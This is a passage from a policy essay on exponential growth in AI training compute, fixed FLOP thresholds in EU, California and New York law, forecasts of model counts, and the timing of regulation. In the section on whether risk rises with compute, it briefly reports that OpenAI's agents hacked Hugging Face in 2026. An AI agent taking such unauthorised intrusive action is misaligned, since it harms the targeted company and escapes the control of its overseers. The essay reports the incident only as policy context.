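The earliest and latest dates in the second column differ by a factor of 2.6. The lowest and highest levels differ by a factor of about 100 after three years and 2,000 after five.

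The latest date a government can start is the date compute reaches a given level minus the government's own lag. The growth rate can determine whether that start date has already passed. With a two-year lag, the three doubling times put the latest start for a hundredfold rise one month ago, 11 months from now and three years from now. With the AI Act's lag of 63 months, the latest start was 41, 29 or 4 months ago. A slower legislature therefore has less need to know the growth rate, because the latest start is more likely to have passed under every estimate.

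It helps to solve for the doubling time at which the latest start is exactly today:

L / log₂(C / C₀)

For a hundredfold rise, the government is already late if compute is doubling faster than every 3.6 months with a two-year lag, 5.4 months with a three-year lag, or 9.5 months with the AI Act's lag. Epoch AI's interval for the current doubling time, 4.6 to 6.0 months, is narrow enough to show that the two-year rule can wait a while and that the law with the AI Act's lag is overdue. It is too wide to show whether the three-year rule is late, but the government is between five months late and four months early on that rule, so a wrong answer would do little harm.

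*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that training compute could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's level by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It estimated that compute for the largest models doubles every seven months, and that rate alone would lead to that level in January 2029. To be ready by then, a law that took as long as the AI Act would have had to begin by September 2023, half a year before the paper was published. The latest start would be March 2022 if compute doubled every 5.2 months, and May 2025 if it doubled every nine. One reason CNAS gives for preparing rules in advance is that lawmaking is slower than AI progress.

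Errors in the other two inputs are easier to tolerate. If C is wrong by a factor of ten, which is quite possible when nobody knows at what scale a given danger appears, the date moves by 17 months at the current doubling time. An error in the lag moves the starting date by the same amount as the error. Expecting a law to take three years when it takes five therefore moves the date by 24 months, twice the effect of confusing a doubling time of 5.2 months with one of 7 for a hundredfold rise.

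A government can use a rough growth rate to judge whether to start now or about how many months it has, and whether a proposed procedure is far too slow. It cannot use the rate to predict how large the largest model will be on the day a law takes effect. Even Epoch AI's fairly narrow interval of 4x to 6x a year compounds to anywhere from 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold growth over five years, assuming the rate stays constant.

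### How people extrapolate by intuition

Many people extrapolate rather like the linear planner and underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, describe William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's classic 1975 experiment. Participants saw an air pollution index for each year from 1970 to 1974, either as numbers (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) or as a graph, and some had to predict the 1979 value without calculating. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so it would reach roughly 22,000 in 1979. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth. A straight line through the last two values would give about 600.

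Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise a model that fits such answers well. In this model, people do multiply, but the exponent they apply is typically less than a fifth of the true one. If someone applied exactly a fifth of the true exponent to training compute, they would expect five years of fivefold annual growth to raise it only 5-fold, as much as one year actually would. That matches the linear planner's forecast, while the true increase would be 3,125-fold.

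People forecast growth less accurately when they were shown more data. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden the same growth curves as three, five or seven numbers. Forecasts from seven numbers were about a third as high as forecasts from three. Wagenaar and Timmers attribute this to people judging growth from the first few differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the values lie closer together. A regulator who follows every model release may therefore judge the trend no better than one who looks once a year.

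Under the 1978 instructions, students had to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", so they could not justify a low guess by expecting pollution to level off. In some other experiments, that would be a fair reason to guess low.

The bias also shows up in household finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked what a $1,000 purchase would cost in total if repaid in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who guesses $1,200 might well answer 20%. But the borrower pays off part of the debt every month, so the true annual rate is about 35%. Households that underestimated the rate more also borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other characteristics. Other differences between the households could still explain some of this correlation.

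Teichman and Zamir argue that the same bias explains why governments responded late to COVID-19 and climate change. The bias may have contributed, but the experiments tested individuals making quick guesses, and parliaments can act late for other reasons. Much of the AI Act's delay came from negotiations between institutions and from giving companies time to prepare, which would have taken years even if every legislator had understood compound growth.

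Low forecasts about AI can also have causes other than this bias. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) blames "exponential blindness" for repeated underestimates of AI progress, citing the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. Later models exceeded the simple version of that curve, but Ge and colleagues had proposed it for stated reasons, which is not the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured. Forecasters who use formulas have also overestimated growth, as when OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time proved far too short. The remedy for poor intuition is to do the calculation, because adding a margin to an intuitive estimate only produces another guess.

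### Whether instruction helps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments from March 2020, which suggest that a little help partly corrects people's misperception of exponential growth. The participants were Americans recruited online while US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first experiment, they guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average.

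In the second experiment, some participants first read three sentences warning that cases double every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than the control group's. In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Participants who first made four intermediate estimates, at three-day steps, gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as those who answered in one go. Both kinds of help also increased support for social distancing, though the evidence is only moderately strong (p-values of 0.019 and 0.024).

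*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) cites some studies in which other attempts at teaching partly reduced the bias and some in which they did almost nothing. Its participants, 459 students at Swiss universities, made large errors even when they knew about the bias. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) adds that a calculator corrects arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how the process works, and that people strongly overestimate their own accuracy.

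Schonger and Sele got much better results by changing the question. They described a country with 974 cases and growth that would bring the total to about a million in 30 days, and gave each student one of four versions of the question.

| How the growth was described | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
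| Doubles every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

Asking "when" seems to help people reason about the process itself. The arithmetic of logarithms makes errors look smaller, but that doesn't explain the last column, which counts everyone who erred in one direction, regardless of the size of the error. A student who assumed too low a growth rate would err in that direction on either question.

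The timing rule depends on when compute will reach a given level, such as when it will be a hundred times larger if it doubles every five months. Rough estimates work best for this kind of question, and it is also the kind people are most likely to answer correctly. Charts with a logarithmic axis can also help. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but noisy exponential curves too low, and a logarithmic axis reduced the error.

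### How far an epidemic is a good comparison

In March 2020, the US epidemic was doubling every three days, so it grew fivefold in a week. Training compute takes a year to grow that much. The AI Act took a little over five years, which is equivalent to a little over five weeks of the epidemic at that rate.

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a transmission model to reported cases, deaths and travel data from 3,142 US counties, then reran the spring with the mid-March control measures introduced earlier. Their preprint estimated that acting one week earlier would have avoided 56.5% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and that acting two weeks earlier would have avoided 89% of both. By these estimates, the first week would have cut infections by a factor of 2.3, and the second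 by a further factor of 4. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a similar study of England, estimated that locking down one week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%.

These simulations assume that the public would have complied just as well with measures introduced when there were few visible deaths. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty, economic worries and logistics make early action harder in practice than in a model. Still, there is little doubt about the direction of the result.

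A lockdown lowers the growth rate of infections, so starting one a week earlier reduces every later case count. Most AI rules require developers to test models or report on them, and do not slow the growth of compute. Introducing such a rule a year earlier would cover one more year of models, which may be well worth having, but it would not make the largest model of 2030 any smaller. Only a rule that directly limited training compute would resemble a lockdown in this respect.

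Case counts also measure harm directly, because twice as many infections mean roughly twice as many people ill. The danger of a training run does not rise in proportion to its FLOP. The harm from delaying AI policy by a year depends on which abilities appear during that year, so nobody can calculate it from the growth rate.

Policymakers also have more time to learn about AI than they had in early COVID-19. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that waiting for more information sometimes gives the greatest expected benefit, but that early COVID-19 grew too fast for anyone to wait. A legislature can see several generations of AI models while it debates a single law, and can amend the draft as it goes. Developers can read the draft too, and some will change what they do before the law takes effect.

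## Legal compute thresholds while compute grows

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. These thresholds stay fixed unless someone changes them. As training compute grows, the largest models pass a threshold first and cheaper, less advanced ones follow, so the law covers more of the industry each year.

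### What the laws say

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government on training plans and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
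| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework from companies with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative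 or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The text on ai-act-law.eu lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The 2026 Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, the National Law Review reports.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but California used the higher threshold in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", so developers cannot avoid the threshold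 by switching number formats. It also counts any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Every developer above California's compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Of these developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

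New York copied California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the amending bill, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

### How quickly the frontier leaves a threshold behind

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months. Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year gives a range of 15 to 20 months, and growth of 2.5x a year would take 30 months.

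In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP was GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, 23 months later in February 2025. Compute grew almost exactly fivefold a year between the two models, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The gap was six months longer because Grok-3 exceeded its threshold by a factor of 4.6, while GPT-4 exceeded its threshold by a factor of 2.

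Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 50 times the EU's compute threshold and 5 times the American one. The EU now presumes that a new model trained with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute poses systemic risk. In March 2023, only the most advanced model in the world would have crossed that threshold.

### Forecasting the number of models

A regulator's workload depends on how many models exceed the compute threshold, not on how far the largest one exceeds it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number to the end of 2028 in three steps.

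The forecast first projected the compute used for all AI work. Past data on training implied growth of 6.3x a year, and a detailed supply forecast implied 3.4x. The lower figure got three times the weight, which produced a median of 4.1x. The forecast then assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of training compute, and models between 10 and 100 times smaller than the largest took 8.6%. A program drew models at random from each size class until it had used up the compute for that class. It repeated the whole forecast 1,000 times with different growth rates and different sizes for the largest run.

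These proportions have a useful consequence. Each size class gets about ten times as much compute as the class below, but its models are also about ten times as large, so every class contains roughly the same number of models. Call that number n per year. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed threshold is t × log₁₀ g orders of magnitude below the frontier after t years, so the number of new models above it each year is

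n × log₁₀ g × t

and the total since the frontier crossed the threshold is

½ × n × log₁₀ g × t²

Exponential growth in compute therefore makes the number of models above a fixed threshold grow with the square of time, which is faster than linear but much slower than exponential. This matches what Kumar and Manning found. Their median for models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. With 15 models per order of magnitude, fivefold annual growth and a start at Grok-3's release, the formula gives 78 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with their median of 81. At their growth rate of 4.1x, it gives 69.

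Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length, which together gave growth of 4.6x a year. It then extrapolated the number of notable models released each year, which had been rising by 18% annually, and assumed that their training compute would be distributed below the largest run as it had been in the past.

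| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's ranges run from a conservative scenario, in which investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion, to an aggressive one, in which it reaches $1 trillion by 2030.

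The two forecasts are close for 2026, but after that Epoch AI's is about a year ahead. Both use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. The database also misses many models well below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. As 10²⁵ FLOP falls further behind the frontier, these forecasts will increasingly undercount the models above that threshold.

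### The forecasts against the counts so far

Using their model, Kumar and Manning estimated that 23 AI models were above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025, the count was about 30, after six new models in two months. Two models were above 10²⁶ FLOP. In June, Epoch AI reported over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45. Linear growth from 23 to 45 would have reached 34 by midyear, so the forecast was on track at that point.

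The figure for 2026 is harder to check. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the coming months, which fits a median of 32 new models for the year. But many of the newest models have no public compute estimate, and an error in a single estimate can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The two estimates for GPT-4.5, for example, fall on either side of 10²⁶ FLOP.

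Kumar and Manning also used their model to estimate past counts, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the model took its proportions from those same years and some intervals were very wide. For example, the interval for the number of models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023 was 36 to 128, and the observed number was 54.

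The number of models also differs from the number of regulated models. The EU cannot regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might count them as two.

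The growth rate matters less for planning a regulator's budget than for predicting the largest training run. If compute grew 2.5x a year instead of 5x, the largest run after four years would be one-sixteenth as large. The number of models above a fixed threshold would be only 43% lower, because it depends on the logarithm of the growth rate.

### Raising the threshold on a schedule

A legislature could write future threshold increases into the law, for example fivefold a year. The threshold would stay at the same distance from the frontier if the forecast were right, but any error would compound. A schedule that rises too slowly covers more models than intended, while one that rises too fast eventually overtakes the frontier, after which the law covers no new models.

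Raising a threshold at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have caused the second kind of failure. If a government had set its threshold at a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's compute in late 2017 and doubled it every 3.4 months, the threshold would have been 26 times GPT-3's compute by the time OpenAI trained that model in 2020. No known model since would have come near it.

The next table compares rules that all start with a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run. For each rule, it shows how many times larger than the threshold the largest run is after four years. The number in brackets is how many models are released above the threshold per year, assuming 15 per order of magnitude of compute.

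| How the threshold changes | Compute grows 2.5x a year | 5x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 390x (39) | 6,250x (57) | 100,000x (75) |
| Rises 5x a year | 0.6x (none) | 10x (15) | 160x (33) |
| Rises 2.5x a year | 10x (15) | 160x (33) | 2,560x (51) |
| Always a tenth of the largest run | 10x (15) | 10x (15) | 10x (15) |
| Yearly review, effective a year later | 63x (27) | 250x (36) | 1,000x (45) |

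The last row shows the position just before each new threshold takes effect, when the gap is widest.

A legislature that wants its threshold to rise on a schedule should therefore choose a slower rate than the growth it expects in compute. Even if spending on training stopped rising and compute grew only 1.49x a year because chips got cheaper, a threshold rising 2.5x a year would take about four and a half years to overtake the frontier, leaving time to amend the law.

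### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Regulators can set a threshold relative to the largest existing model without forecasting compute growth. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that identifies the largest model every three months, then applies its rules to any new model whose training compute is within one order of magnitude of that model's, or above it. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028. The median would be 6 to 8 with a margin of half an order of magnitude, and 20 to 24 with a margin of one and a half orders.

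The median is stable, but the count may vary from year to year. For a margin of one order of magnitude, the 90% intervals have lower bounds of 6 or 7 models and upper bounds of 25 to 35. The historical counts were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator that staffs for 15 models a year could have to handle twice that many.

A single unusually large training run can also distort the threshold this rule sets. With Grok 4 as the largest run, a threshold one order of magnitude lower is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exempt nearly every other new model, even though those models would be no safer than before. Basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs would make the jump smaller. The regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest runs used, which companies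 increasingly don't disclose, so it would have to require confidential reports.

A moving threshold is less of an obstacle to planning than developers might claim. It is tied to the largest training run to date, so it can only rise. A company that plans a model below the current threshold can be sure the finished model will be below it too.

Kumar and Manning raise the harder question of whether the risk depends on a model's absolute compute or on its distance from the frontier. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, such a model remains dangerous when the frontier reaches 10²⁸ FLOP, but a relative threshold would stop covering it. If the worry is about new abilities, those should appear first in the largest models, which a relative threshold would still cover.

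### Revenue and cost tests

A revenue test limits the heavier duties to companies that can afford them, regardless of how much compute grows. The original RAISE Act classed developers by how much they had spent on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

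Revenue in this industry also grows exponentially, so $500 million is another fixed threshold that companies will cross. A company whose revenue triples every year goes from $50 million to $500 million in 25 months. But there are far fewer companies than models, so the number above the threshold should stay manageable. The threshold's weakness is that a well-funded new company with little revenue would face only the lighter duties, even if it trained the largest model in the world. Both laws also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, which delays the heavier duties for a company that grows suddenly. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its law, noting that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

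Under the original RAISE Act, a frontier model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. When chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, so the FLOP equivalent of the cost threshold rises at the rate chips improve, recently about 1.49x a year. Frontier compute grows much faster, so a cost threshold still falls behind, but more slowly than a fixed FLOP threshold.

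### Capability tests and periodic review

Testing what a model can do requires no forecast of compute growth, and the EU already combines such a test with its threshold by letting developers contest the presumption. The difficulty is the workload, because each case needs a judgement about a different model. If developers contested the presumption for half the new models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median estimates imply 16 cases in 2026 and 24 in 2028. That increase is modest, and raising the threshold would reduce it.

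Capability tests also come late, because a developer can calculate a model's compute before training begins but cannot test the model until it exists. California's law requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know in advance that the rules will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria better than a capability threshold does, and also the third when the regulator can inspect the compute records.

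A periodic review corrects errors in the forecast before they build up, as the last row of the table shows. The remaining error depends on how often reviews happen and how long it takes to act on them. California's department has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change a definition by regulation. Amendments replaced this with recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass another bill to change a definition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and need only include recommended changes "if any".

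The Commission has the stronger power because it can act without a new law, but it has been slow to do so. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change. At fivefold annual growth, compute more than triples in those nine months.

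The Commission has a reason to be cautious about changing the threshold, because companies need to know which rules apply to them. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how well flexibility fits with legal predictability. A published rule for future changes would serve both better than an open-ended power to amend the threshold. For example, the Commission could commit to setting the threshold each January at a tenth of the compute used in the fifth-largest known training run, and to explaining any exception.

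### Capable models below the threshold

Although growing compute is a reason to raise thresholds, better algorithms are a reason to lower them. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP three years from now will be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. To stay at the same level of capability, a threshold would have to fall by two thirds every year, from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4 × 10²³ in three years. A relative threshold would instead rise as compute grows. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the effective compute a developer could use without crossing it would grow fifteenfold a year.

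A developer can also stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model. DistilBERT needed 3% of the compute used to train the model it was distilled from. At that ratio, distilling a 10²⁷ FLOP model would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the American threshold. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act covered distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final version has no such clause, and neither does California's law.

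Compute that a model uses while answering questions does not count towards any of these thresholds. Developers can raise performance a good deal without adding to the training total by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts at a problem and keeping the best one. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore stays outside both state laws however much compute it uses to answer questions. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason does count in California and New York, so those laws include some of the compute behind these improvements.

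The standard reply is that a compute threshold is only a first filter. Kumar and Manning, following a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler, describe it as a way to find models that deserve a closer look. On this view, the threshold will flag some harmless models, and the closer look will then rule them out.

This is a better answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models than to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. A model below the threshold gets no closer look unless the law provides another way to cover it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model based on its capabilities or impact. California and New York define a frontier model by compute alone, so the legislature would have to change the definition to cover a small but dangerous model, which would be on the market in the meantime.

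How much this matters depends on how long a dangerous capability stays confined to large models. A new capability usually appears first in a model far above the threshold, whose developer has to report on it. That gives regulators some warning before smaller models catch up. If catch-up efficiency improves 16x a year, Scher's median, a capability that first takes 10²⁷ FLOP would fall below California's threshold in about ten months, which is less than the year between the state's reviews.

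## Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Growth in compute gives governments a reason to act early only when combined with other claims. The full argument has five premises:

1. Training compute is growing exponentially.
2. It will keep growing for at least as long as a rule takes to make.
3. The risk from AI rises with compute.
4. Governments cannot make rules much faster than they do now.
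5. Acting too late costs more than acting too early.

OpenAI made most of this argument in 2018, when it wrote that "we must get out ahead of these trends". The only specific policy it suggested, in a later addendum, was more public funding for academic AI research. CNAS went further in 2024, calling for a regulatory framework straight away because waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that institutions should prepare now because AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

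In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### Growth during the policy lag

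The record since 2010 leaves little doubt that compute has grown exponentially, but it is less certain that this growth will last until a new law takes effect. Known construction plans support fivefold annual growth into 2027 but not in 2028, so a law that takes three years would probably arrive after growth had slowed somewhat. Even at 2.5x a year, though, compute would grow 16-fold in that time. Today's largest models would be typical of those the law covers only if growth nearly stopped. Relying on a slowdown is also risky, as CSET's 2022 advice to prioritize researchers over compute spending showed.

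Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that even a plateau might not be safe, because computing would keep getting cheaper during the lull and progress could be explosive once it resumed. He asks readers to imagine today's language models arriving when compute was 100 times as cost-efficient. At the recent improvement of 1.49x a year, AI progress would have to stall for more than 11 years to allow a gain that large. A three-year lull would make compute only 3.3 times as cost-efficient. Chips might also improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying so many.

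His point about adoption is more convincing. Companies would keep building existing AI into their products during a lull, so a flaw in the next generation of models would affect far more people at once. Meanwhile, politicians would probably have lost interest.

### Whether risk rises with compute

The harm a model does depends on its training compute, its abilities and what people let it do. Leicht notes that early chatbots' flaws had little practical effect because nobody depended on the chatbots. A model becomes more dangerous without further training when a company lets it run software or move money.

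Some lawmakers have therefore focused on how AI is used. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, two members of Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. WLRN reports that the bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for ways to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

Compute is still a good first filter for deciding which developers should test their models and report the results, but it is a poor measure of total harm. The compute trend is of little use to a government worried about disinformation or job losses, but more useful to one worried about models that could help design a weapon, at least until smaller models catch up.

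### How fast governments can act

Governments can sometimes make rules quickly. President Biden's executive order created reporting duties without a new law, though President Trump revoked them just as quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development without waiting for Congress if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

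But Congress has to grant the power first. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of a wider AI law on 4 June. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills cleared a committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

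The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It is still unclear what Congress will do, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

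The possibility of quick emergency action is therefore a reason to pass the enabling law early. Developers also need to prepare, because an order to suspend a system achieves little if its developer cannot shut it down. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to do so.

Forethought doubts that governments could respond in time even if they acted quickly. It calculates that if the last century had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This comparison assumes that AI does much of scientific research, which growth in compute alone does not guarantee. Forethought accepts that advanced AI could help governments make decisions, which is a reason to leave some problems until later. But it argues that other problems will arrive before that help does,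 and that people can agree to share power only before someone has gained too much of it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The claim that late action costs more than early action faces a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, the harms are clear, but control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause.

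Waiting makes AI harder to control because training costs are falling. CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, training a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in three years, and many more developers could afford it.

Early rules can fail to cover what later needs regulating. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Uncertainty about future rules can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. Implants are very different from language models, so the 35% figure is a poor guide to the size of any effect on AI.

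*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the record of controlling such risks since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, but they caught up with the problem, partly because the pollutants were familiar even when the technology was new. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to analyse, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection.

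A few companies also do most frontier training, which makes early control easier. But general-purpose AI also fits the article's description of a hard case, a technology with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. And policy can catch up later only if the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible, a condition the article applies to its own examples of success.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later and keeping several technical options open. A legislature can apply this to its own rules by making early laws easy to amend or repeal, so that a mistaken forecast does much less harm.

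### The option value of waiting

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. In the economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), it is a reason to postpone deployment rather than regulation.

Each sector of their model economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike, then μ changes at the rate

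dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear, so λ is 0.05. Three years without a disaster would reduce μ only to 17.7%, and ten would reduce it to 13%. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

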